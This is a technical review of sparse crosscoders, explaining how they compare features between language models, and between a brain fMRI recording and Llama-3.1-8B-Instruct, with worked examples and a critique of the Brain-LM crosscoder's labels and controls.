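Shared features have an advantage when the dictionary is small. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, a shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in both systems, so its net benefit is twice that of a specific feature. When the dictionary can't hold every feature, a specific one has to be active more often to be included, and it may end up combining several unrelated patterns. They tested this on synthetic data with known features. With 700 true features and 1,024 places in the dictionary, the specific features were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 places, this difference disappeared. In the real models they compared, specific features were active about ten times as often as shared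 ones. The Brain-LM crosscoder also has 1,024 features, and language probably requires far more than 700, so the crosscoder's specific features may well combine unrelated patterns too.

### Keeping only the strongest features

Many recent crosscoders have no sparsity penalty. A TopK crosscoder keeps the *k* strongest features for each input, sets the others to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. A common variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With 100 inputs and a *k* of 64, it keeps the 6,400 strongest feature activations in the batch, so a complicated passage can use more than 64 features and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for each input no longer depends on the rest of its batch.

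In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) rank features by strength times the sum of their two decoder lengths. In the worked example, "question" scores 2 × 2 = 4, "refusal" scores 1 × 1 = 1 and "recipe" scores 0. With *k* = 2, the code stays the same and the loss is just the reconstruction error, 0.03. With *k* = 1, "refusal" drops out, B's reconstruction becomes (0, 2) and the loss rises to 1.03.

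Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a decoder vector all the way to zero. In the example, the decoder vector for "refusal" in A could now be (0, −0.1) because this removes a small error, even if that error was only noise. Specific features therefore tend to have a short decoder vector in the other system, and researchers have to decide how short it must be for a feature to count as specific.

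A limit on the number of active features also discourages splitting a shared feature in two. Suppose the crosscoder replaced "question" with one feature for A, at strength 2.1, and another for B, at strength 1.9. With the penalty, the loss would fall slightly, from 2.03 to 2.01, because each reconstruction improves while the sum of strengths times lengths stays the same. If the dictionary had room for a fourth feature, training would favour the split, and the shared concept would appear as two features, each specific to one system. With *k* = 2, the split would use both places and leave none for "refusal". This is one reason Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it because the penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

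However, the limit has its own bias, which favors shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and a specific feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. The shared feature is selected because its total is 1.2, although the specific one reduces the error more in its own model. When they gave each model a separate limit, more features appeared specific to the chat model, but the number that passed their tests for being truly specific did not increase.

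### What crosscoders found in base and chat-tuned models

Lindsey and colleagues first compared two models by training a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it came from. A base model has learned only to continue text, and further training, called fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. The decoder lengths clearly separated the features into those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand specific features. The decoder vectors of nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. They could not immediately interpret most of the features specific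 to one model.

The two specific groups were nearly equal in size, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this symmetry repeatedly in Anthropic's models. It did not appear in an open replication on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, or in their own synthetic data, where the group sizes followed the true proportions. They concluded that the symmetry probably came from Anthropic's models or training set-up, not from the method.

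Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with both kinds of crosscoder, each using about 100 active features per token. In the version with the penalty, 3,176 features were labelled as specific to the chat model, but most of these labels were wrong. The BatchTopK version learned features that were easier to interpret, including one for users stating something false, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

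They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They replaced the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructed with the corresponding part from the chat model, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This removed 78% of the difference in next-word predictions at the start of a response, but only 59% over the whole response. Swapping in the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more of the difference over the whole response. The features therefore captured part of the difference between the models, but a list of shared and specific features can leave out much of what distinguishes two systems.

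A base model and its chat version start from the same weights, so their activations have much the same layout. Brains and language models don't share a starting point. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) studied a case closer to this in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two small language models separately on the same text, one a standard "dense" network and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the decoder lengths did not form three clear groups. Using cut-offs chosen along a continuous range, they counted 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

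In an earlier version without special treatment of shared features, many features counted as shared although their decoder vectors pointed in unrelated directions. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the crosscoder overstates what the models share. This is weak evidence, because separately trained networks have no reason to store the same concept along the same direction. For a brain and a language model, the directions can't be compared, because the decoder vectors have different numbers of entries. The claim that a brain-LM feature means the same thing on both sides must therefore rest on when the feature is active.

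### Encoding from one system and decoding to all

A crosscoder needs the activations of both systems to compute its code. Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, developed for image models, need only one. Each model *m* has its own encoder, which computes a code from that model's activations alone:

*f* = TopK(*W*ᵐ(*x*ᵐ − *b*ᵐ))

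At each training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes a batch of its activations and uses the code to reconstruct the activations of every model. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors. Because any model can be the source, every encoder has to produce codes that work with every decoder.

In the worked example, if the code comes only from A, "question" gets a strength of 2.1, but "refusal" stays at zero because nothing in A's activations indicates a refusal. B's reconstruction is then (0, 2.1), and its error rises from 0.01 to 1.04. The crosscoder avoided this error only because its encoder also received B's activations. A universal autoencoder's error therefore measures how well one system can be predicted from the other, much as an encoding model's error does. A crosscoder can reconstruct both systems well even if neither could predict the other.

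Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal autoencoder with 6,144 features on three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer). A code from any one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the other two, although it reconstructed its own model's activations best. The team identified shared features by comparing how often each feature was active when the code came from each model, instead of comparing decoder lengths. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often for all three models, but features that are active equally often may still respond to different images. When a feature was active for one model, it was active for the other two on the same input only 27–34% of the time on average, although the figure was much higher for the most important features. Some features were active only for DINOv2, including several that respond to perspective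 and depth.

Thasarathan and colleagues then looked for the same features in SAEs trained on each model separately. Depending on the model, only 23–38% had a reasonably close match. They suggest that joint training finds features that separate training misses. Joint training may also favour features that help with all three models, even if they are not the most natural description of any one of them.

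A crosscoder feature can have similar decoder lengths for both systems and still depend mainly on one of them. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of several language models. The decoder lengths were spread almost evenly over the layers, which suggested that the features belonged to all of them. The researchers then set one layer's input to zero at a time, measured how much each feature's strength changed, and found that the average feature depended on only about two layers. A feature of a brain-LM crosscoder could also contribute to both reconstructions while its strength came almost entirely from the LM. This seems likely because LM activations contain no measurement noise, which makes them a more reliable source for the code. Such a feature would show that the LM's activations help predict the brain recording, but not that the feature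 can be detected in the recording itself.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, compared a universal autoencoder with a crosscoder on four language models of about a billion parameters each. On average, the universal autoencoder explained 76% of the variance in the activations and the crosscoder explained 57%, while separate SAEs explained 83%. About three-quarters of the gap between the two shared methods came from one model, Gemma-3, for which the crosscoder explained only 23%. An average over systems can therefore hide a very poor reconstruction of one of them, so researchers should report the variance explained separately for the brain and the LM. Ognev and colleagues' own method, which has a separate encoder for each model and sometimes selects the active features using one model alone, explained 80%.

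### What a crosscoder assumes

**Paired inputs.** Every training example must contain activations of both systems for the same input. This is easy for a base model and its chat version, which split text into the same tokens. For models that split text differently, Ognev and colleagues extend a window in each token sequence until all the windows contain the same text, then take the activations at the last token of each window. If researchers match words to brain scans with the wrong timing, a feature in both systems appears to be active at different times in each. A single list of feature strengths can't fit both systems, so the crosscoder may find two system-specific features instead of one shared feature.

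**Linear decoders.** Each feature adds a fixed pattern to each system, scaled by a strength that both systems share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) traces this to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts roughly as directions in activation space. Suppose both systems respond to questions, but B's response levels off, so that responses of 1, 2 and 4 in A correspond to 1, 2 and 2 in B. One feature with equal decoder lengths would overshoot B by 2 on the strongest question. The crosscoder could correct this with a second feature that subtracts from B alone. The decoder lengths would mark that feature as specific to B, although it represents only a difference in the shape of the response, not a separate concept.

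The method also assumes that only a few features are active for any input. Minder and colleagues connect this to superposition, which works only if each feature is active on a small share of inputs. But some influences on a brain recording are persistent, such as the loudness of a voice, which affects the auditory cortex throughout a story. A crosscoder can represent such an influence only by keeping a feature active nearly all the time, which uses up one of the *k* features it can activate per input, or by spreading the influence over several features that mainly represent something else.

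## The Brain-LM crosscoder: design and results

The Brain-LM crosscoder takes a brain as one of its two systems. Researchers had previously applied crosscoders only to language models, according to Aoki (青木), Hamada, Orita, Kawahara and Sakai of Waseda University. Their six-page paper appeared in March 2026, without peer review.

The Brain-LM crosscoder is meant to address a limit of encoding models, which run in only one direction, from the LM to the brain. Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for the words on which an encoding model's predictions were furthest off, and concluded that LMs capture social, emotional and physical knowledge poorly. This approach can find things that the brain represents and the LM lacks, but not the reverse, because an encoding model gives little weight to LM activations that don't help it predict the brain. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both the brain recordings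 and the LM activations, so in principle it can find both kinds of difference.

### Preparing the two inputs

The brain input is a single scan of participant UTS03, with about 90,000 voxels. The LM input comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. 青木 and colleagues use the residual stream after the 16th of its 32 layers, which fits the earlier finding that middle layers predict brain activity best.

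The participant hears a voice, but the LM processes only the transcript. Loudness and tone of voice can therefore reach the crosscoder only through the scans, except where they correlate with certain words. A feature for an angry tone would appear brain-specific, although an LM that processed audio might have it too.

Before training, 青木 and colleagues divide every scan by the average norm of the training scans, and every LM vector by the average norm of the training LM vectors. They use the same divisors for the validation and test stories. The training scans and training LM vectors then both have an average norm of 1, so neither system dominates the loss just because its values are larger.

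The two inputs have equal lengths but are not equally informative, because much of a scan's variation is noise, while the LM vector contains no measurement noise. The loss treats noise and response the same way, so reconstructing a pattern caused by breathing lowers it as much as reconstructing an equally large response to the story.

### One set of weights for reading and writing

In the crosscoders described so far, the encoder and decoder have separate weights. The Brain-LM crosscoder uses the same weights for both, an arrangement known as tied weights. With B for the brain and L for the LM, feature *i* gets the initial strength

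*d*ᵢᴮ · *x*ᴮ + *d*ᵢᴸ · *x*ᴸ + *b*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢᴮ and *d*ᵢᴸ are its decoder vectors, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The more a scan resembles the feature's brain pattern, the larger the first term; the second term does the same for the LM. TopK then keeps the 64 strongest of the 1,024 features and sets the other 960 to zero. From the resulting code *f*, the two decoders rebuild the scan and the LM vector in the usual way.

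The limit applies to each scan separately, not to a batch, so a dense passage and a plain one both get 64 features. The decoders have no constant term, so if the average of the LM vectors is far from zero, some features have to stay active most of the time to supply it.

Tying the weights halves their number, from about 192 million to 96 million, which helps with so few scans. It is also relevant to a problem that Demou and colleagues found in crosscoders with separate weights, where a feature could contribute to many layers' reconstructions while its strength came from only about two of them. With tied weights, if a feature adds a large pattern to the brain's reconstruction, its strength must also depend on that pattern in the scan.

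That only partly solves the problem, because a noisy scan may resemble every decoder vector weakly. Suppose a feature's two decoder vectors both have length 0.7 and both inputs have length 1. If the LM input has a cosine of 0.6 with its decoder vector and the scan has a cosine of 0.1 with its own, the LM contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the feature's strength and the brain contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Six-sevenths of the strength comes from the LM, even though the decoder vectors are equally long.

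### Training and unused features

The loss adds the squared reconstruction errors of the two systems and a small auxiliary term:

‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + ‖*x*ᴸ − *x̂*ᴸ‖² + α*L*ₐᵤₓ

The auxiliary term deals with dead features, a side effect of TopK. A feature that never makes the top 64 doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss doesn't update it and it stays unused.

To revive such features, 青木 and colleagues randomly pick up to 512 of those that have been inactive for a full pass through the training data. They use only these features to reconstruct what the main reconstruction missed in both systems. The squared error of this second reconstruction is *L*ₐᵤₓ, and its weight α is 1/32. The settings follow Minder and colleagues and earlier work on sparse autoencoders.

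Minder and colleagues compared two LMs, whose activations contain no measurement noise. In a brain scan, the part that the main reconstruction misses is probably mostly noise, so the auxiliary term may revive dead features by fitting them to noise. Having few dead features would therefore not show that the whole dictionary describes language.

The crosscoder is trained for 300 passes through the 58 training stories, in batches of 2,048 scans. The stories contain about 19,000 scans, so each pass takes nine or ten updates, for a total of just under 3,000. Repeating the same scans this many times creates a real risk that the crosscoder will memorise them, which makes the 17 test stories more important.

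### Reconstruction scores

On the test stories, 青木 and colleagues correlated each voxel's recorded and reconstructed values over time. The correlation averaged 0.44 across all voxels. The same calculation for the 4,096 numbers in the LM vector gave an average of 0.52.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a reconstruction can account for after the best rescaling. If all voxels had a correlation of 0.44, that share would be 19%. For the LM, it would be 27%, which is low for a system without measurement noise. The small dictionary probably contributes, as does splitting 64 active features between the two systems. But the average also weights all 4,096 numbers equally, while training concentrates on those that vary most, so the crosscoder may preserve more of the LM's total variance than the score suggests.

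青木 and colleagues compare the 0.44 with average correlations of about 0.1 from two earlier studies with encoding models, one of them by LeBel and colleagues. They take the difference as a sign that brain responses contain features that LM activations alone cannot explain. That is very likely true, but the comparison can't establish it, because an encoding model predicts a scan only from LM activations, while the crosscoder receives the scan as input and rebuilds it from 64 features.

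Head movement, breathing and scanner faults can affect thousands of voxels in a fixed pattern, and a single feature is enough to capture each pattern. The crosscoder picked up some of this noise, since several brain-specific features have striped brain patterns that 青木 and colleagues attribute to the scanner. A sparse autoencoder trained on the scans alone might also reach 0.44, in which case the LM would have contributed nothing to that score.

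A small invented crosscoder illustrates the difference. It has two voxels and an LM vector with two entries. The first voxel responds to descriptions of places, and the second contains only scanner noise.

| Feature | Brain decoder | LM decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Place | (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0) |
| Scanner noise | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

When the participant hears about a place, the scan is (1, 0.5) and the LM vector is (1, 0). With tied weights, "place" gets a strength of 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.4, and "scanner noise" gets 0.5. The reconstructed scan is 1.4 × (0.7, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.98, 0.5), which is close to the actual scan in both voxels.

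If we compute the code from the LM vector alone, without the scan, "place" gets 0.7 and "scanner noise" gets 0, so the reconstruction is (0.49, 0). The first voxel comes out at half its proper size, which doesn't affect its correlation over many scans. The second stays at zero because scanner noise can't be predicted from the text. In this example, the average correlation would fall from about 1 to about 0.5, entirely because the reconstruction no longer includes scanner noise, which is unrelated to language.

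### Encoding from the language model alone

The same step gives a fairer test of the real crosscoder. Researchers would drop the brain term from the encoder, so that the code becomes

*f* = TopK(*D*ᴸᵀ*x*ᴸ + *b*)

where *D*ᴸ is the table of all the LM decoder vectors. They would then decode this code into voxels and correlate the result with the recordings, as before. This score would answer the same question as an encoding model's score, namely how well the LM's activations predict the brain. For a direct comparison, a ridge regression should use the same layer, delays, voxels and stories. 青木 and colleagues don't report such a test.

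Dropping the term without further training would lower the crosscoder's score for a reason unrelated to what the LM represents. In the invented example, the strength of "place" fell by half. A feature specific to the LM would keep its full strength, so LM-specific features would push shared ones out of the 64 available slots. The score would then drop because LM-specific features contribute little to reconstructing the brain recordings. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the decoders fixed and training a new encoder that receives only LM activations. They could also train the crosscoder from the start the way Thasarathan and colleagues train their universal autoencoder, with the code coming from only one system at each step.

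Lepori and colleagues found that sparse features taken from the LM alone predicted about as well as full activations. If the Brain-LM crosscoder did much worse than ridge regression on this test, the likely causes would be its small dictionary and limited training data, not sparsity in general.

Even if the LM-only score were low, we wouldn't know how much of the remaining 0.44 is a response to the story and how much is noise. UTS03 heard several stories more than once, so researchers could separate the two by computing the code from the scan of one hearing and comparing the reconstruction with the scan of another. Most noise differs between hearings and would lower this score, while the brain's consistent responses to the story, including those the LM lacks, would raise it. The test would need repeated stories that the crosscoder had not trained on. If the score stayed well above the LM-only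 score, that would be good evidence for brain-specific features related to the story.

### How the researchers interpreted features

To find out what a feature represents, 青木 and colleagues find the moment in each test story when the feature is strongest. They take the text the participant heard in the eight seconds up to that moment, which covers the four delays used for the LM vectors. They rank these passages by feature strength, read the highest-ranked ones and look for a common theme. Each of the 17 stories supplies only one passage, so no single story can dominate the list.

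青木 and colleagues present three features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. One has brain and LM decoder vectors of nearly equal length, while in the other two, one system's vector is much longer. The ratios in the table follow from the scores they report, and the word counts refer to the ten example passages in their appendix.

| Feature | Interpretation | Decoder lengths | Words per example passage |
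|---|---|---|---|
| 694 | places | about equal | 20–22 |
| 1013 | negative emotion | brain five times the LM | 11–18 |
| 462 | colloquial speech | LM three times the brain | 28–35 |

Each feature also has a brain decoder vector with one value per voxel, so 青木 and colleagues can display the feature on a map of the cortex. The map shows where the feature contributes most to the reconstructed scan. It provides a second source of evidence because the interpretation of the text doesn't depend on voxel locations.

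### Feature 694: places

In one example passage for feature 694, the narrator remembers a restaurant on the edge of a cliff. In another, a wildlife biologist lands on the island of Little Diomede. The third, about the good feeling of winning a prize that then goes back into storage, fits the label less well.

On the cortical map, the feature has relatively large weights in the intraparietal sulcus and the transverse occipital sulcus, two grooves towards the back of the brain. Earlier studies linked these areas to scene processing. This is the most convincing of the three cases, because the text and the anatomy support the same interpretation. When 青木 and colleagues shuffled the scans in time, far fewer features counted as shared, so the balance between the two decoders depends on the scans being matched to the right text.

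However, the anatomical evidence comes from visual inspection of the map. 青木 and colleagues report no statistical test of whether the feature's weights in these areas are larger than those of other features. The argument would be considerably weaker if a feature unrelated to places were also strong in these areas.

### Feature 1013: negative emotion

Three of the four passages printed for feature 1013 mention becoming confrontational, wanting revenge on childhood bullies and being depressed. The fourth, about gradually starting to remember something, has no obvious negative emotion. All four would also fit a label such as "the narrator describes a change in their own state of mind", and these examples aren't enough to choose between the labels.

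The brain weights are relatively large between the retrosplenial cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex. 青木 and colleagues cite earlier work in which the retrosplenial cortex responded to emotional stimuli and the prefrontal cortex was active in regulating negative emotion. But both areas have many other functions. Researchers also associate the retrosplenial cortex with memory, which would fit the alternative label at least as well.

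Because the feature's LM decoder vector is short, 青木 and colleagues suggest that the LM may not represent negative emotion to the same extent as the brain, which agrees with the result from Zhou and colleagues. Tone of voice could also explain the short vector, since a storyteller probably sounds different when talking about revenge or depression, and only the participant hears that difference. Comparing the feature's strength with acoustic measures of the recording would help distinguish the two explanations.

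Selection is also a concern, because 青木 and colleagues say that many brain-specific features were hard to interpret from their passages. These features get most of their strength from the scan, so noise can determine when they peak, and the accompanying text is then arbitrary. Some arbitrary sets of passages will still appear to have a theme. If one passage in ten mentions distress, the chance that at least three out of four random passages do so is about 0.4%. Among 300 features, about one would be expected to meet that threshold by chance, and a reader might notice many other themes.

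A standard precaution is to write down a feature's label, then have someone who doesn't know the feature's activation strengths use the label to predict which new passages activate the feature. 青木 and colleagues don't report such a test for any of the three features.

Poor matching between inputs can also create features that look specific to one side. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders with activations from the same LM on both sides. When the activations matched exactly, no features looked specific. When the two sides came from different halves of the data, 50 to 200 times as many features looked specific as when that LM was compared with a version trained further on mathematics. Brain scans are matched to their transcripts much more loosely than two LMs are matched to each other, because the blood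 response is slow and attention lapses.

### Feature 462: colloquial speech

The passages for feature 462 are full of hesitations, corrections and phrases such as "I'm like" and "you know". 青木 and colleagues suggest that the LM represents this kind of language distinctively because most of its training text was written. They show no cortical map for this feature, whose brain decoder vector is short.

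Another possibility is that the features track how fast the narrator was speaking. If the printed passages are complete, each covers eight seconds, so its word count indicates the speaking rate. The passages average 31 words for the LM-specific feature (462), 21 for the shared one and 16 for the brain-specific one. Every passage for feature 462 has more words than any passage for the other two.

Feature 462 could plausibly respond partly to the number of words per second. 青木 and colleagues use a Lanczos filter, as LeBel and colleagues do, and if theirs also sums word vectors, fast speech produces larger LM vectors. With tied weights, a larger LM vector gives a higher strength to features with long LM decoder vectors, as long as it points in roughly the same direction as they do. Colloquial language would then appear in the feature's top passages because people speak quickly when they act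 out a conversation.

Ten passages are far too few to settle this, and fast speech and colloquial speech may be hard to separate in these stories. But the check is easy because the dataset includes word rate as a separate feature. Researchers could correlate word rate with the strength of feature 462, or divide each LM vector by the number of words that went into it and retrain the crosscoder. If the feature's top passages stayed the same, the original interpretation would be much stronger.

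### The version listed at ICML 2026

*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features between the Human Brain and Language Models* is a later report on the method, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) for 2026. The listing includes only an abstract, without scores, settings or the number of participants, and doesn't specify whether the work belongs to the main conference or a workshop. The abstract shows two changes, in how features are labeled and in which features are brain-specific.

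| | March 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the labels | lengths of the decoder vectors | predictive contribution to each system |
| Shared | places | no example in the abstract |
| Brain-specific | negative emotion | body, family and action |
| LM-specific | colloquial speech | colloquial expressions |

The abstract doesn't define "predictive contribution". A natural measure would be how much worse the reconstruction of each system becomes when a feature is removed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a related method to compare training stages of one LM, estimating the effect of setting each feature to zero instead of relying on decoder lengths alone.

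The two criteria can disagree. Suppose a feature with strength 1 adds a pattern of length 0.7 to the reconstructed scan. If the pattern is exactly what the other features missed, removing it raises the squared error by 0.7² = 0.49. If the pattern comes from noise in the training scans and is unrelated to the test scan, removing it lowers the error by 0.49. The decoder length is 0.7 in both cases, but only the first feature improves the reconstruction. A label based on contribution can therefore exclude patterns that don't carry over to new stories. But if the scan itself remained part of the encoder's input, scanner noise would still count as a contribution.

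Colloquial language is LM-specific in both versions, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on comparing decoder lengths. But the second version isn't an independent replication, because it also uses fMRI recordings of people listening to natural language, quite possibly from the same dataset. If it also prepares the LM vectors in the same way, speech rate could affect both results.

The brain-specific findings have changed more. The March paper presents one hand-picked brain-specific feature, negative emotion, while the ICML abstract lists body, family and action as typical topics of such features. Neither mentions the other's topics, but the findings are compatible. Negative emotion may still be a brain-specific feature without being typical, or it may no longer count as one under the new criterion.

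Both lists are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that LMs capture social, emotional and physical knowledge poorly. Negative emotion counts as emotional, family as social, and body and action as physical. But these categories cover so much of what people tell stories about that many other results would also have fit them. A stronger test would be to name the expected brain-specific topics in advance and look for them in listeners whose data were not used to choose the labels.

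## When a feature counts as shared and when as specific

A crosscoder gives each feature two decoder vectors but doesn't label the feature as shared or specific. Researchers add the label afterwards using a rule they choose, and a different rule can give the same feature a different label.

### The relative difference score

青木 and colleagues compare the lengths of the two vectors. With B for the brain and L for the LM, feature *i* gets the score

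*r*ᵢ = (‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖ − ‖*d*ᵢᴸ‖) / max(‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖, ‖*d*ᵢᴸ‖)

The score is 1 if the feature contributes only to the brain's reconstruction, −1 if it contributes only to the LM's, and 0 if both vectors are equally long. Features that score between −0.2 and 0.2 count as shared, those above 0.5 as brain-specific, and those below −0.5 as LM-specific. Features that fall between these ranges get no label.

Because the formula divides by the length of the longer vector, the shorter vector is 1 − |*r*| times as long as the longer one. Feature 1013 has a score of 0.80, so its LM vector is a fifth as long as its brain vector. Feature 462 has a score of −0.67, so its brain vector is a third as long as its LM vector. At the cut-off of 0.5, one vector is half as long as the other, so a "specific" feature can still contribute a good deal to the other system.

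Researchers who compare two language models use similar scores with stricter cut-offs. Minder and colleagues rescale the same score to run from 0 to 1 and count a feature as exclusive if it scores above 0.9 or below 0.1. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues divide one length by the sum of both and use cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05. The table shows these cut-offs as ratios.

| | Specific if the shorter vector is at most | Shared if the shorter vector is at least |
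|---|---|---|
| 青木 and colleagues | 1/2 of the longer | 4/5 of the longer |
| Minder and colleagues | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 1/19 | no fixed cut-off |

By Minder and colleagues' rule, feature 1013 would sit right on the border and feature 462 would have no label.

The score also ignores how much a feature matters. Two vectors of equal length get a score of 0 whether they are long or very short. The percentage of features that count as shared therefore does not measure what percentage of brain activity, or of LM activity, is shared.

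### Labels from contribution and from transfer

The later version of the method, *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features*, labels features by their predictive contribution to each system. If this contribution is measured as the rise in error after removing a feature, the label still depends on how researchers scale the rise. Suppose removing a feature raises the error by 1% of the variance in the scans and 4% of the variance in the LM vectors. The feature looks four times as important to the LM. But if only a fifth of the scan variance is a repeatable response to the story, the feature accounts for 5% of that part and looks about equally important to both. Researchers can make this correction using a noise ceiling, which is an advantage over comparing raw lengths.

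*Crosscoding Through Time* pairs the relative decoder length with an estimate of each feature's causal effect. The estimate uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive a result is to a feature as the feature's strength rises from zero to its actual value. In a Brain-LM crosscoder, this is possible only on the LM side, because researchers can put altered activations back into a network and let it continue, but can't do the same with a brain scan.

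Another criterion is whether a feature has a similar effect when translated from one system to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the LM that 青木 and colleagues use. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and applied it to each feature's decoder vector. They added the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated vector to the second's, and an LM judge rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means that the map failed to reproduce the feature's effect in the second model.

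Half of the test would work on brain data, although nobody can steer a listener in this way. An encoding model is already a linear map from LM activations to voxels, so passing a feature's LM decoder vector through it gives a predicted brain map, which researchers could correlate with the feature's own brain decoder vector. A close match for feature 694, the places feature, would support its "shared" label with evidence from outside the crosscoder. If a feature is truly LM-specific, its predicted map should be no stronger than that of a random direction in the residual stream.

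### What the shuffled control rules out

In the Brain-LM crosscoder, 24% of the 1,024 features (about 246) count as shared. 青木 and colleagues scaled both inputs to the same average length, which could have made many decoder vectors equally long whatever the data. To check, they shuffled the scans in time, pairing each LM vector with a scan from another moment, and retrained the crosscoder with all other settings unchanged. Only 4% of the features (about 41) then counted as shared, and the scores formed two separate peaks.

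This is good evidence that the scaling, the tied weights and the limit of 64 active features don't produce the balance by themselves. The remaining 41 features roughly indicate how often the label appears by accident. If matched data produced the same number of accidents, one shared feature in six would be spurious. The true number may be lower, since a crosscoder that has real shared features to learn has less room for accidental ones. 青木 and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much either percentage varies between runs.

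The shuffling control breaks every link between the text and the scans at once, so we can't tell from the drop to 4% which link was responsible. Speech rate is one candidate, since it can affect both inputs. A feature for "many words" would then have two long decoder vectors, count as shared and disappear after shuffling, just as a feature for places would. Position in the story is another candidate, because brain signals can drift during a recording and LM activations may change as the preceding context gets longer.

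Narrower controls could separate the effects of meaning, speech rate and slow drifts. Researchers could shuffle scans only among moments with the same number of words, which would break the link with meaning but keep the link with speech rate. Any features that still counted as shared would probably do so because of speech rate. To test for slow drifts, researchers could shift each story's scans by a minute or so, which keeps neighbouring scans together. Both controls might well leave more than 4% of the features shared, and the excess would be the part of the 24% that has little to do with meaning.

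### Stripes, voices and mental images

A long brain vector shows that a feature helps to reconstruct the scans, but scans contain more than the brain's response to words.

Feature 288 is the clearest case of a brain-specific feature that has nothing to do with language. Its top passages have no recognisable theme, and its cortical map is striped. 青木 and colleagues attribute the stripes to multiband imaging, in which the scanner records several slices of the brain at once. A disturbance at one moment affects all of those slices and can leave regular bands. The feature's score still makes it brain-specific under the rule, because it contributes to the scans and hardly at all to the LM vectors.

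青木 and colleagues suggest finding such features by their total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring voxels:

TV(*d*) = Σ |*d*ᵥ − *d*ᵤ|, over all pairs of neighbours *v* and *u*

In a row of six voxels, a feature with weights 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 has a total variation of 1, while a striped feature with weights 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 5. Both vectors have the same norm, so the relative difference score can't distinguish them. Total variation would miss artefacts with smooth maps, which breathing might produce, and it might flag a real feature with a finely patterned map. A more general check would be to compare several hearings of the same story, as already suggested for the reconstruction scores.

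Features for loudness, pitch or prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech) need a different check, because the spoken story includes sound that the LM never receives. Researchers could use regression to remove acoustic measures from the scans before training, or replace the text model with one that processes audio. If a feature's label then changed between shared and specific, the original difference came from the input.

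Mental imagery is harder to classify. A listener who hears about a restaurant on a cliff may picture it, and visual areas may respond. The brain and the language model both received the words that prompted the image, but only the brain went on to form a picture. A researcher studying how people respond to stories would want to keep such a feature. One studying the language system would want to exclude it, and could mostly do so by training the crosscoder only on voxels in language areas.

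### How scan noise moves the score

Noise can also make a shared feature look LM-specific. 青木 and colleagues divide each scan by an average length that includes noise, so the noisier the scans are, the smaller the story response is after this division.

Suppose a feature accounts for the same share of the brain's response to the story as of the LM vector. If that response makes up a fraction *q* of the scan's squared length, and the noise is spread thinly over many patterns, the feature's brain vector will be about √*q* times as long as its LM vector, so its score will be about √*q* − 1.

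| Story response as a share of the scan | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.11 | shared |
| 50% | −0.29 | none |
| 20% | −0.55 | LM-specific |

The feature is equally important to both systems in every row. A share of 20% or less is quite plausible for a single hearing averaged over the whole cortex, so the brain may also have some of the features labeled LM-specific.

Two things can instead make a shared feature look specific to the brain. If the LM vectors have a large component that is the same for every passage, dividing by their length shrinks the part that varies, just as noise does for the scans. 青木 and colleagues don't describe subtracting such a component. Noise can also lengthen a feature's brain vector if it has the same spatial pattern as the feature. Suppose the story response has a variance of 1 in each system, and noise with the feature's exact brain pattern adds a variance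 of 1. With tied weights and a single feature, the best solution is the direction in which the combined data vary most. Its brain part has a length of 0.85 and its LM part 0.53, instead of 0.71 each without the noise, which gives a score of 0.38. The feature drops out of the shared group because the crosscoder's error is lower when it reconstructs the noise along with the response.

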